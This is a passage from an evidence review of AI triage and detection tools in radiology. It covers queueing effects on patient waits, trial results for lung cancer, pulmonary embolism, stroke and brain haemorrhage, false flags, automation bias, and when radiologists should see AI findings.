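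Making the tool more sensitive reduces the number of missed patients but can make each of them wait longer. Suppose the manufacturer raises the sensitivity to 99% and the specificity falls to 60%, so that the tool flags 46% of the busy list. The average wait for patients with the disease falls from 3.8 to 3.5 minutes, but a missed patient now waits 44 minutes, 19 more than without AI. The change may still be worthwhile, because the tool misses 1 in 100 patients with the disease instead of 1 in 10. A department that looked only at the average would not notice the longer wait for missed patients. Thompson and colleagues found that the time saved rises at first as a tool flags more exams, then falls. It reaches zero when the tool flags everything, because the list is then back in order of arrival.

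Another assumption of the model is that AI does not change how long an exam takes to read. On a congested list, small changes in reading time can outweigh the effect of reordering. If checking the tool's flags lengthened the average reading by six seconds, from 5 minutes to 5.1, the average wait over all exams would rise from 95 to 159 minutes on the congested list and from 25 to 29 on the busy list. Shorter readings have the opposite effect. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) found that even normal chest X-rays, which the triage tool had put last, were reported faster, because software that drafted the reports had also cut reading time.

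The worked example overstates the harm from a single tool in one respect, because it applies the tool to every exam on the list. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's predictions with records from an academic hospital that used a tool for lung clots. The model predicted time savings of 29.6 minutes in working hours and 2.1 minutes at other times, and the records showed 22.2 and 2.8. The radiologists who read these scans also read many exams that the tool did not analyse, so only 0.3% of the exams they read showed a clot. With the study's inputs, the tool would flag about one exam in 200. The time that one patient gains, spread over the other 199, lengthens their waits by at most half a percent.

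For a department with one narrow tool and a long, mixed list, the delay to other patients is probably too small to matter. Staffing makes more difference. In the same study's model, a fourth radiologist would have reduced the saving during working hours to almost nothing, because few patients would have been waiting.

### The longest waits and a limit on them

An average wait can look acceptable while a few patients wait far too long. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) examined this risk in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, an early simulation of the chest X-ray list at a university hospital in Hamburg. The simulated AI looked for eight findings and sorted the list by how urgent two radiologists had ranked them, with pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) first. The researchers used 1,408 exams to measure how quickly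 X-rays arrived and how quickly radiologists reported them, and another 600 to estimate how common each finding was. The simulation covered 11,000 days and about a million X-rays.

The team tested the AI at two settings. The first limited false alarms to 5% for each finding but missed 18% of pneumothoraces, while the second limited misses to 5% but raised more false alarms. They then added a maximum waiting time to the first setting, after which any X-ray moved to the front of the list regardless of the AI's result. The times below are in minutes and run until the report is finished.

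| Order of the list | Pneumothorax, average | Pneumothorax, longest | Normal X-ray, average | Normal X-ray, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-in, first-out | 80 | 890 | 80 | 940 |
| AI, few false alarms | 36 | 1,178 | 114 | 2,093 |
| AI, few misses | 37 | 1,293 | 102 | 2,094 |
| AI, few false alarms, with maximum wait | 39 | 979 | 114 | 1,412 |
| A perfect AI | 30 | 320 | 132 | 2,087 |

The AI more than halved the average wait for patients with pneumothorax, but the longest wait rose from about 15 hours to nearly 20 because the AI missed some cases and moved them towards the end of the list.

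The more sensitive setting did not help the patients whose pneumothorax the AI missed. The longest wait rose further, to 1,293 minutes, probably because it depends on a single unlucky patient. A million X-rays at this hospital would include about 38,000 with a pneumothorax, and missing 5% of them still leaves 1,900. More false alarms also put more exams ahead of each missed patient.

The maximum waiting time worked much better. It cut the longest time for pneumothorax to 979 minutes and added only 3 minutes to the average. Baltruschat and colleagues conclude that it solves the problem of missed patients, but this slightly overstates the result, since 979 minutes is still an hour and a half longer than the worst case without AI. Still, the rule does not depend on the AI being right. It also helps patients with normal X-rays, whose longest time fell from 2,093 minutes to 1,412.

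If the limit on waiting time is too short, every exam reaches it and the list returns to order of arrival, as Baltruschat and colleagues point out. This is most likely when the list is congested. In the worked example, a one-hour limit would rarely apply on the quiet list, but it would apply to a large share of unflagged exams on the congested list, where they wait almost two hours on average. A department would have to set the limit for its most congested days and accept losing some of the tool's benefit on those days.

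The last row of the table shows that even a perfect AI, which never misses a finding, leaves some normal X-rays waiting for almost 35 hours. Better software cannot shorten those waits, because they result from the ranking itself. For a patient whose X-ray really is normal, the delay may only be an inconvenience. But "normal" here means only that the X-ray is free of eight findings. The ranking also ignored severity. Baltruschat and colleagues note that a large area of collapsed lung can be more dangerous than a small amount of fluid around the lung, though their ranking puts the fluid first.

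### Several tools, and conditions that no tool looks for

The worked example divides patients by whether they have the tool's target disease, but on a real list, a patient without that disease may have another urgent one. If a department's only triage tool looks for bleeding in the brain, the patient with a suspected lung clot from the first section moves down the list each time the tool flags another patient's scan.

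Mastrianni and colleagues extended the queueing model to handle several tools and several diseases at once, in software they call multi-QuCAD. A department can choose how the tools combine. Under the priority protocol, all flagged exams go ahead of unflagged ones and are read in order of arrival. Under the hierarchical protocol, the department ranks the diseases, and exams flagged for the most urgent one go first.

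Their main example is a list of brain CT scans. Some patients have a blocked large artery, which shows on CT with contrast dye. Others have bleeding that shows on CT without dye, either subdural haemorrhage, between the brain's outer coverings, or subarachnoid haemorrhage, in the space around the brain. The researchers ranked the blocked artery as most urgent, then subarachnoid and then subdural haemorrhage. They simulated tools for the blocked artery and subdural haemorrhage, but not for subarachnoid haemorrhage, and gave them the average accuracy of FDA-cleared products.

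The table shows the size of the effect, calculated from the worked example's formulas and the paper's inputs. Each exam takes 30 minutes to read, the traffic intensity is 0.8, and all flagged exams are in one group. Waits are in minutes.

| Condition | No AI | Tool for blocked arteries only | Tools for blocked arteries and subdural haemorrhage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked artery | 120 | 11 | 18 |
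| Subdural haemorrhage | 120 | 127 | 16 |
| Subarachnoid haemorrhage | 120 | 127 | 144 |

With one tool, patients with either kind of bleeding wait about 7 minutes longer. Adding a second tool reverses this for patients with subdural haemorrhage, but adds 7 minutes to the wait for patients with blocked arteries, who now share the front of the list with them. Patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage wait 24 minutes longer than they would without AI. They are ranked as more urgent than the subdural patients but wait nine times as long. These waits change because the flagged share of the list rises from about 6% with one tool to 23% with two. The reassuring result for a single narrow tool therefore does not carry over to a department that keeps adding them.

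Ranking the diseases does not help the subarachnoid patients. Mastrianni and colleagues found roughly the same delay for them under both protocols, because a ranking only rearranges exams that a tool has flagged. A less accurate subdural tool does help them. It analyses every scan taken without dye, and when it mistakes a subarachnoid haemorrhage for a subdural one, that patient moves up. If it raises enough false alarms, the subarachnoid patients wait less than they would without AI, while the subdural patients lose part of their gain. Improving the subdural tool's specificity can therefore lengthen the wait for subarachnoid patients.

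The brain example is partly artificial because the accuracy figures for the subdural tool come from products that look for bleeding inside the skull in general, and a real product of that kind would be meant to flag subarachnoid haemorrhage too. The model also assumes that the tools' errors are independent and that one radiologist reads everything, which makes both the savings and the delays as large as they can be. Testing the extension would require a department to record every condition on its list and when each exam was opened, and Mastrianni and colleagues had no clinical data for this. They knew of no earlier work that had quantified the delay to patients whom triage tools push back. They warn that studies may miss this delay if they measure waits only for patients with the disease a tool looks for.

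### What the radiologist gives up

When AI reorders a worklist that was in order of arrival, a patient's place starts to depend on the AI's reading of the scan, which no person has checked.

Radiologists correct the AI's false alarms sooner than its misses. A scan wrongly flagged as urgent moves to the front of the worklist, where the radiologist dismisses the alarm within minutes and the other patients wait only slightly longer. When the AI misses a clot, the scan goes to the back and is among the last the radiologist reads, although this is the error that most needs correcting. The radiologist may spot the clot as soon as they open the scan, but if the patient's condition has already worsened, the correct report comes too late to undo the harm. Triage therefore takes effect before a radiologist can review it, even though a radiologist eventually reads every scan.

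The radiologist also cannot find the missed patient earlier by being more careful. In the worked example, 82 of every 100 exams are unflagged, and one of them shows the disease. Nothing on the list distinguishes it from the other 81. To find it sooner, the radiologist would have to open unflagged exams ahead of flagged ones, which would delay the exams the tool is meant to speed up.

A tool that marks exams without moving them lets the radiologist choose the reading order by weighing the flag against the reason for the request and how long the patient has already waited. But if the radiologist always opens flagged exams first, patients wait in the same order as if the software had rearranged the list.

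The treating doctor can also telephone and ask for an immediate reading. Thompson and colleagues included such requests in their model and gave them priority over the AI's flags. Even when these requests made up half of all exams, the tool saved patients with the disease about as much time as before. A department therefore loses little of the tool's benefit by putting doctors' requests first. A call can speed up the reading for a patient the AI missed, but only if the doctor already suspects that something is wrong. When a patient has an unsuspected clot on a scan ordered for another reason, no one makes that call, and the wait depends entirely on the scan's place in the worklist.

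## Does AI triage speed up care in practice?

The queueing model predicts how much sooner a radiologist will open a flagged exam. The patient benefits only if the next test or treatment comes sooner, which depends on how much of the total delay comes from waiting for the report. A patient with suspected lung cancer may wait weeks for a CT scan after the report, while one with a major stroke may need an operation within the hour.

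### Faster X-ray reports, but no faster cancer diagnosis

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports LungIMPACT, the largest randomised trial of this question. The trial covered 93,326 chest X-rays taken on referral from primary care between July 2023 and December 2024 at five NHS trusts, the bodies that manage public hospitals in England.

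The researchers randomised days rather than patients. On some days, the software (qXR, from Qure.ai) sent the worklist a notification for every X-ray it classified as abnormal, so that staff could report those first. On other days it sent no notifications. On both kinds of day, the software analysed every X-ray, and the radiologists and specially trained radiographers who wrote the reports could see its marks. The trial therefore tested the effect of prioritisation rather than of having AI.

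| Median time from X-ray to | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| CT scan, all patients who had one | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan, if within 14 days of the X-ray | 8 days | 8 days |
| Diagnosis of lung cancer | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Cancer stage at diagnosis did not differ significantly. The median time to CT is longer than the time to diagnosis because many of the CT scans counted were unrelated to the X-ray, such as those done after a later emergency visit.

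Thirteen hours is only about 1% of 46 days, and even if the whole saving had carried through to the diagnosis, the trial was far too small to detect it. The result for diagnosis is compatible with anything from 17% faster to 16% slower, or about a week either way. The result for CT is more precise and is compatible with a gain of at most 7%. The trial shows that waiting for the report was a small part of the delay, but it does not prove that prioritisation has no effect on diagnosis.

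Most of the delay came after the X-ray was read, as patients still had to hear the result, get a CT appointment and see a specialist. UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer* quotes Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, as saying that the NHS "simply could not respond at the same pace". England's national pathway calls for a CT within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray. Only 477 CT scans in the trial took place that soon, 241 with prioritisation and 236 without.

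An earlier study by members of the same team had a very different result. Radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious findings for a CT the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. That study was much smaller, with 49 cancers, but it changed both when staff wrote the report and what happened afterwards, whereas LungIMPACT deliberately left the rest of the pathway unchanged.

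### When the software and the report disagreed

The software and the report disagreed about at least one finding on 28,261 X-rays, or 30.3% of the total. Experienced chest radiologists and reporting radiographers reviewed 26,505 of these. They skipped the other 1,756 because they had set a limit on reviews of common, less serious findings.

The reviewers recommended some action for 4,994 X-rays, or 18.8% of those they reviewed. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 6,750 (23.9%), because it counts the 1,756 unreviewed X-rays as if they all needed action. Most of the recommendations (3,077) were for the patient's general practitioner to follow up an incidental finding. Another 1,231 were for a CT because of suspected lung cancer or a nodule (a small spot in the lung).

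Not all of these are findings that the report had missed. An X-ray entered the review if the software and the report disagreed about anything, so a report could have described a tumour correctly and differed from the software only on heart size. On the reviewed X-rays, the experts rejected two-thirds of the software's positive findings (28,133 of 42,108), which suggests that staff who overruled the software were usually right.

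The exceptions can be serious. Doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 558 patients during the study, and the time to diagnosis varied greatly with the software's result and the findings in the X-ray report.

| Software's result | Report | Patients with cancer | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 22 | 50 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 53 | 106 |
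| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

For the 53 patients whose X-rays the software flagged but the report called normal, the person writing the report had access to the software's marks. A shorter queue could not have helped these patients, because their delay began with what the report left out. If doctors had diagnosed them as quickly as the 450, the typical patient would have learned the diagnosis about two months sooner, a far larger gain than 13 hours.

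It is not clear how many of the 53 were avoidable. "Abnormal" here means the software marked anything at all, which may not have been the cancer. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few cases where the report was definitely wrong, and they have not yet analysed the group in detail. Following up every such flag would also take a lot of work, since the reviewers found nothing to act on in 21,511 of the discordant X-rays.

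### Lung clots: the gain depends on the queue

The best-documented result for lung clots comes from the University of Chicago hospital whose records Thompson and colleagues compared with the queueing model. They measured the time from the end of the scan to the first preliminary report for CT pulmonary angiograms that showed a clot. During working hours, the average fell from 68.9 minutes before the hospital introduced the tool to 46.7 minutes afterwards, a drop of 22 minutes (95% confidence interval 6 to 39). On nights, weekends and holidays, the average fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance, and the median rose slightly, from 24.7 to 26.0 minutes.

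This was a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed between the periods could have contributed. The records run from January 2018 to April 2022, and most of the second period fell within the COVID-19 pandemic. Thompson and colleagues also had to exclude 5,327 of 16,579 exams, almost a third, because the scan's end time, which staff entered by hand, was later than the report's completion time. A late entry is most likely to cause this error when the report was quick, so the exclusions probably removed many of the fastest reports. The researchers believe this hardly affected the comparison because they applied the same rule to both periods.

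The agreement with the queueing model is encouraging but loose. The model's prediction of 29.6 minutes falls within the observed range, but that range is wide. The prediction also assumes three radiologists on duty. The department usually had three or four, and with four the model predicts almost no saving, which does not match the records. The study is therefore better evidence that triage helps when a queue has formed than it is for any particular number of minutes saved.

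Other hospitals' results fit that idea fairly well. In a study by Batra and colleagues, summarised by Medical Xpress (2023), reports on scans with a clot took 47.6 minutes with AI and 59.9 without. The gain came from a shorter wait, as reading time hardly changed. During regular hours, only exams ordered as routine gained, because those already marked as urgent had a short wait to begin with.

The largest gain Thompson and colleagues cite was for unsuspected clots on scans ordered for other reasons. In one study, the median time to the report fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148 minutes. However, another study of unsuspected clots found no significant change, so a long queue may be necessary for a large gain but is not enough on its own.

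### Moving the exam or only announcing it

The time saved may also depend on how the software delivers its result. *Systematic review on the impact of deep learning-driven worklist triage* (Momin, Cook and colleagues, *European Radiology*, 2025) covered 38 studies. According to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the review found that tools that reordered the list cut turnaround time by 43.7%, while tools that only sent a notification cut it by 7.6%. The average saving was 29.7 minutes for chest diseases, 20.5 for stroke, 12.3 for lung clots and 4.3 for bleeding in the brain.

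A plausible explanation is that a radiologist can overlook or postpone a notification, whereas a reordered list makes the flagged exam the next one to open. But the comparison is between different studies, not the same department with and without reordering. The review also found larger gains for outpatients and where the condition was common. If departments with long outpatient queues are more likely to choose reordering, the queues account for part of the difference. Some triage studies also changed more than the order of exams. In Singapore, Sridharan and colleagues also added software that drafted the reports.

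### Stroke: eleven minutes sooner

When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, doctors can often perform a thrombectomy, passing a thin tube through a blood vessel, usually from the groin, to pull the clot out. Brain tissue dies while the patient waits, so AI triage has the best chance of changing outcomes in these cases.

Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, ran a randomised trial at four stroke centres in the Houston area. They switched the software on at all four, one at a time, about six weeks apart. The order was random, except that the academic hospital went last because it had more staff to prepare. The staggered start helped to separate the software's effect from general improvement over time.

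The software, from Viz.ai, analysed each scan within about five minutes and sent an alert to the stroke team's phones. Team members could view the images and message one another in the same app. Among the 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the median time from arrival to the start of the procedure was 100 minutes before activation and 88 minutes after. After adjustment for age, sex and stroke severity, the reduction was 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2).

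The trial did not find that patients recovered better. Three months later, 42% of patients treated after the AI was activated could live independently, compared with 32% of those treated before, but this difference could be due to chance. By the previous section's estimate, saving 11 minutes would leave about 3 patients in 100 with less disability, an effect too small for a trial of 243 patients to detect.

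Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, a statistically significant drop that is hard to attribute to saving 11 minutes. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues have no clear explanation, but they note that patients treated after the AI was activated had somewhat fewer blockages of the internal carotid artery, which carry a higher risk of death, and fewer serious bleeds.

The trial also can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the rest of the package. The group messaging may have helped the team prepare in parallel, and staff may have worked faster because colleagues could see the alert and the time. The trial included only patients who had a thrombectomy, so it doesn't show how often false alerts interrupted the team or how long other patients' scans waited.

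Before-and-after studies tend to report larger savings. El Rai and colleagues cite one in which the time to thrombectomy fell by 23 minutes, twice the saving in the Houston trial. Another, summarised in *Artificial intelligence in transitional care*, found a saving of 15 minutes at the main hospital and 37 minutes for patients transferred from smaller ones. Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), one of whom worked for Viz.ai, also reported faster treatment in *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke*. Hospitals constantly work to shorten these times because their certification as stroke centres depends on them, so some of the savings in before-and-after studies may come from changes other than the software. But transfers may offer more time to save, and the Houston trial excluded them.

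### Brain haemorrhage: mixed results

Software can produce a result for a brain haemorrhage before a radiologist does, but using that extra time to deliver care earlier has proved harder. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a study of 375 emergency patients, the AI result was ready after 12 minutes on average and the radiologist's after 71.

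In *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, Savage, Tanwar and colleagues tested an Aidoc tool in routine use. The study covered nearly 10,000 head CT scans from 2021 at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*. Enesco writes in *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* that reports on scans with bleeding took an average of 147.1 minutes without AI and 149.9 minutes with it. Both averages left plenty of time to save, so a short queue is not an obvious explanation for the null result.

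Accuracy did not improve either. The radiologists' specificity was 99.8% without AI and 99.3% with it. In 1,000 patients with no bleeding, that would mean about 2 false diagnoses without AI and 7 with it. The difference is small, but it suggests that radiologists do not catch every false flag, even when they read every flagged scan.

Other studies found gains in some settings. In *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, the median delay before a radiologist opened an outpatient's scan was 35 minutes if the tool had flagged it and 326 minutes if it had not. In the emergency department, where radiologists already read scans quickly, the delays were 14 minutes for flagged scans and 16 minutes for unflagged ones. The study compared flagged with unflagged scans on the same list, so some of the 291-minute gap for outpatients may be extra waiting that the tool imposed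 on unflagged scans rather than time saved on flagged ones.

The evidence on outcomes is weak. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* cites a before-and-after study in which the average hospital stay for patients with a brain haemorrhage fell from 10.9 to 9.6 days after one hospital introduced AI triage. Reading scans minutes or even hours sooner is unlikely to shorten a stay by more than a day on its own, so other changes at the hospital probably contributed.

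### How many flags are false

A tool's usefulness also depends on how often its flags are right, which varies greatly with prevalence. The tool in the Chicago study had a sensitivity of 90.6% and a specificity of 89.9% in the manufacturer's submission to the FDA. About 15% of the hospital's CT pulmonary angiograms showed a clot. The table compares 1,000 such exams with 1,000 chest CTs that doctors ordered for other reasons, assuming that 2% of those show a clot and that the tool is equally accurate on them.

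| Per 1,000 exams | 15% have a clot | 2% have a clot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 136 | 18 |
| False flags | 86 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 61% | 15% |
| Clots that the tool misses | 14 | 2 |
| Chance that an unflagged exam shows a clot | 1 in 55 | 1 in 470 |

At 15% prevalence, most flags are right and a radiologist has good reason to respond quickly, but at 2% the radiologist dismisses more than five false flags for every real clot. A department could avoid most of these false flags by running the tool only on scans for suspected clots, but it would lose the chance to find unsuspected clots days earlier.

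False flags also take time to dismiss. According to a finding cited in the systematic review of haemorrhage tools, radiologists spent 74 seconds longer on exams that the AI had wrongly flagged. At that rate, the false flags in the previous section's worked example would add almost 7 seconds to the average reading time, which would lengthen the average wait on the busy list by about 4 minutes.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alarms when most of them are false. Woznitza and colleagues describe two ways it could affect radiologists. After checking many flagged exams, they may become less alert to disease on exams that the software calls normal, or they may stop trusting the software and dismiss a correct flag. People who reported X-rays in LungIMPACT said they dismissed most false findings quickly. This keeps the workload down, but it could also lead someone to overlook a real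 cancer among the 53.

There is little direct evidence of how quickly alert fatigue sets in. In the Houston trial, staff kept using the app after activation, and treatment times did not rise again during the remaining months. But a stroke alert concerns an emergency for which the whole team is already preparing, so this result is a poor guide to how radiologists will respond to repeated false flags on routine scans.

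### Exams without a flag

A missing flag can mislead too. In the 15% column, a patient's chance of having a clot falls from about 1 in 7 before the software runs to 1 in 55 if it raises no flag. A radiologist can expect most unflagged scans to be free of clots, but one who searches them less carefully will miss some of the 14 clots that the tool missed. The tool also detects only clots, so a missing flag is not evidence against pneumonia or a tumour.

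Among patients with cancer in LungIMPACT, reports noted an abnormality on 450 of the 503 X-rays the software had flagged (89%), but on only 22 of the 55 it had not (40%). False reassurance may explain some of this gap, but so may faint tumours, which are hard for both software and people to see. The trial cannot separate the two explanations because the software's results were available on every X-ray in both arms. Still, someone has to read unflagged exams properly. The 22 patients whose unflagged X-rays were reported as abnormal had a median time to diagnosis of 50 days, compared with 177 days for the 33 whose X-rays were classed as normal by both the software and the report.

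The radiologist therefore has to answer flags quickly enough for the earlier reading to help, while reading every other exam as carefully as they would without a triage tool. These tasks compete for time, and stroke alerts make the first one harder because they reach the treating team at the same time as the radiologist. In Houston, the alert often arrived before the images were available in the hospital's main viewing system. The treating doctors could check the images on their phones, so a clinician could still review the result before treatment, though not necessarily a radiologist.

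Speeding up lung cancer diagnosis could also change the radiologist's role. UCLH BRC describes a redesigned pathway where an AI flag automatically triggers a CT booking and a specialist referral before the patient leaves. Woznitza and colleagues add a safeguard in which a person reviews the flagged X-ray immediately, and further tests follow only if that person confirms the finding. False flags would otherwise take up scarce CT appointments, but the hospital then needs someone free to read the X-ray while the patient is still in the building. The unflagged X-rays still have to be read that day or the next.

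## Should radiologists see AI findings before or after their own reading?

A radiologist can check and overrule the marks and scores from a detection or diagnosis aid, but the marks also influence where the radiologist looks (see the first section). The strength of that influence could depend on when the marks appear.

A department can choose among three timings for the AI's findings. The software can show its marks as soon as the exam opens, or hold them back until the radiologist has searched the images and committed to a reading. It can also wait until the radiologist has signed the report, then compare the report with its own result.

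| When the AI result appears | What the radiologist can still correct | Cost in time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | Any AI error, before signing | Varies; some studies find faster reading, others slower | The radiologist never forms an opinion without the AI |
| After the radiologist commits to a reading | Any AI error, and the radiologist's own first reading | A full unaided reading plus a second look | A wrong AI result can still overturn a correct reading |
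| After signing | The report, by issuing a corrected version | None during the reading; someone must review the disagreements later | The treating doctor may have acted on the first version |

AI marks shown from the start do not reliably save time. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, the median reading time fell from 6 seconds to 3, with no significant change in accuracy. But in *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, reading time rose from 107 to 122 seconds for the junior reader and from 89 to 103 seconds for the senior reader, perhaps because they checked the marks in addition to doing their usual search.

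Holding back the AI's marks until the radiologist has done a full reading almost always adds time, because the radiologist then has to take a second look. If that second look took 10 seconds, the average wait on the busy list from the queueing example would rise from 25 to 32 minutes. A department therefore needs evidence that the delay prevents errors.

### False marks and missing marks

Automation bias can lead a radiologist to accept a false mark, such as a box around a lymph node that the software has labelled a clot, or to overlook disease that the software left unmarked.

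In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard score in which higher numbers mean greater suspicion of cancer. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

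| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably overstate the harm. The AI was wrong on 12 of 40 exams, an error rate few hospitals would accept. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so the middle column reflects the help readers got from correct advice as well as their own skill. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not to a product they use every day.

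In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested how a commercial AI product's mistakes affected readers. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The set deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed. The median reader found 71% of these (about 10) without AI and 39% (5 to 6) with it. Practice is unlikely to explain the drop, since it should have improved the second reading.

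False marks had the opposite effect. On 14 mammograms without cancer that the software had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. One explanation is that the software showed a score beside each mark, and a low score could reassure a reader who was already worried. It displayed anything that scored at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI.

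Missing marks reduce detection only for the cancers that the software misses. Suppose it misses 10 of every 100 cancers. If readers' detection rate for those 10 drops from 71% to 39%, they find about 3 fewer, so the marks on the other 90 must help them find more than 3 extra cancers for the tool to do more good than harm. A good tool could well do this, but a department that looked only at the overall detection rate would not see that some patients were worse off than they would have been without AI.

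Experience seems to protect readers better against false marks than against missing ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries with and without AI. When the software wrongly marked a normal vessel, the share of inexperienced readers' ratings that called the scan unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, inexperienced readers were also the most likely to accept a wrong suggestion when the suggested category was too high. But when it was too low, experience made no difference, according to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*.

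A likely reason is that a false mark shows the reader exactly where to look, and an experienced reader can recognise a normal vessel in seconds. But the reader can find an unmarked lesion only by searching the rest of the image as thoroughly as they would have without AI.

Eye tracking gives some evidence that radiologists search less when they read with AI. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues recorded the gaze of radiologists reading screening mammograms with and without AI. With AI, they fixed their eyes on 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1% and spent 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4 on the regions with lesions, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This is efficient when the AI's marks are right, but reading time hardly changed, so the extra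 second left less time for the rest of the breast. The effect may depend on the type of exam. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, found that boxes shown from the start led radiologists to look at more of the lungs and take longer.

### Committing to a reading first

If AI marks steer the radiologist's search, the obvious remedy is to show them after the radiologist's own reading. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the most direct test of this idea, a 2026 study led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: without AI, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps of the areas that had influenced its result. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one BI-RADS-like category, a change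 small enough to be plausible.

Radiologists saw the AI's recommendation before deciding in half of these altered readings, and after making an initial decision in the other half. Deciding first gave them almost no protection against wrong recommendations. They followed the wrong recommendation in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it first, and abandoned a correct first impression in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when they saw it second.

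Some of the 65 radiologists' decisions might have been wrong even without advice, whereas all 61 reversals started from a correct reading, so the second rate is harder to excuse. However, a shift of one category does not always change the patient's care, and the experiment tested wrong scores, not cancers that the AI failed to mark. A radiologist who has already recorded a cancer would have to decide to drop it when the AI does not mark it, which seems less likely than never noticing it. None of these experiments compared the timings on cancers that the AI missed.

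Holding back the AI's marks also leaves a record of the radiologist's first impression, so a department can see who changed their mind, in which direction and whether they were right to. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised their assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed the category, the reasons were fairly evenly split between noticing something they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI, so a resident may feel surer without having learned anything new from the image.

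### Do explanations help?

In Pesapane's experiment, heatmaps roughly halved the rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice, to 17.8% when the AI's recommendation came first and 17.2% when it came second. This seems to conflict with the randomised study in the first section, where explanations did not undo the harm from biased predictions.

The design may have favoured the heatmaps. The heatmap session came last, after the radiologists had read the same mammograms twice. The researchers also altered the recommendation, presumably without altering the heatmap, so a careful radiologist could notice that the two did not match. When real software makes a mistake, the same calculation produces both the recommendation and the heatmap, and the heatmap may look just as convincing. Heatmaps can also point to the wrong place. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a test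 on chest X-rays in which some methods scored between 0.024 and 0.16 for locating disease, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### Is a radiologist with AI better than either alone?

The usual argument for keeping a radiologist in charge of AI is that the two make different mistakes, so together they should outperform either one alone. The lung clot study in the first section found this. But in 2024, five radiology societies warned in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that recent research had put this premise in doubt. In several studies since then, AI helped the radiologists, but they still did worse than the AI alone.

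| Task and measure | Readers alone | AI alone | Readers with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside chest X-rays, agreement with experts (κ) | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Malignant lesions, accuracy (AUC) | 0.801 | 0.911 | 0.880 |
| Blocked bowel in children, sensitivity | 49.7% | 81.7% | 47.6% |
| Blocked bowel in children, specificity | 77.1% | 81.7% | 93.0% |

The first row comes from *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025). A κ of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Eight readers, all residents or medical students, could accept or change findings that the AI had filled in. On balance, their changes made the findings less accurate. Khoobi and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.71 and 0.81 to the readers' critical engagement with the AI's suggestions, and they may be right. The comparison favours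 the AI because it was trained on more than 120,000 X-rays from the same hospital. More senior radiologists might also have made better corrections.

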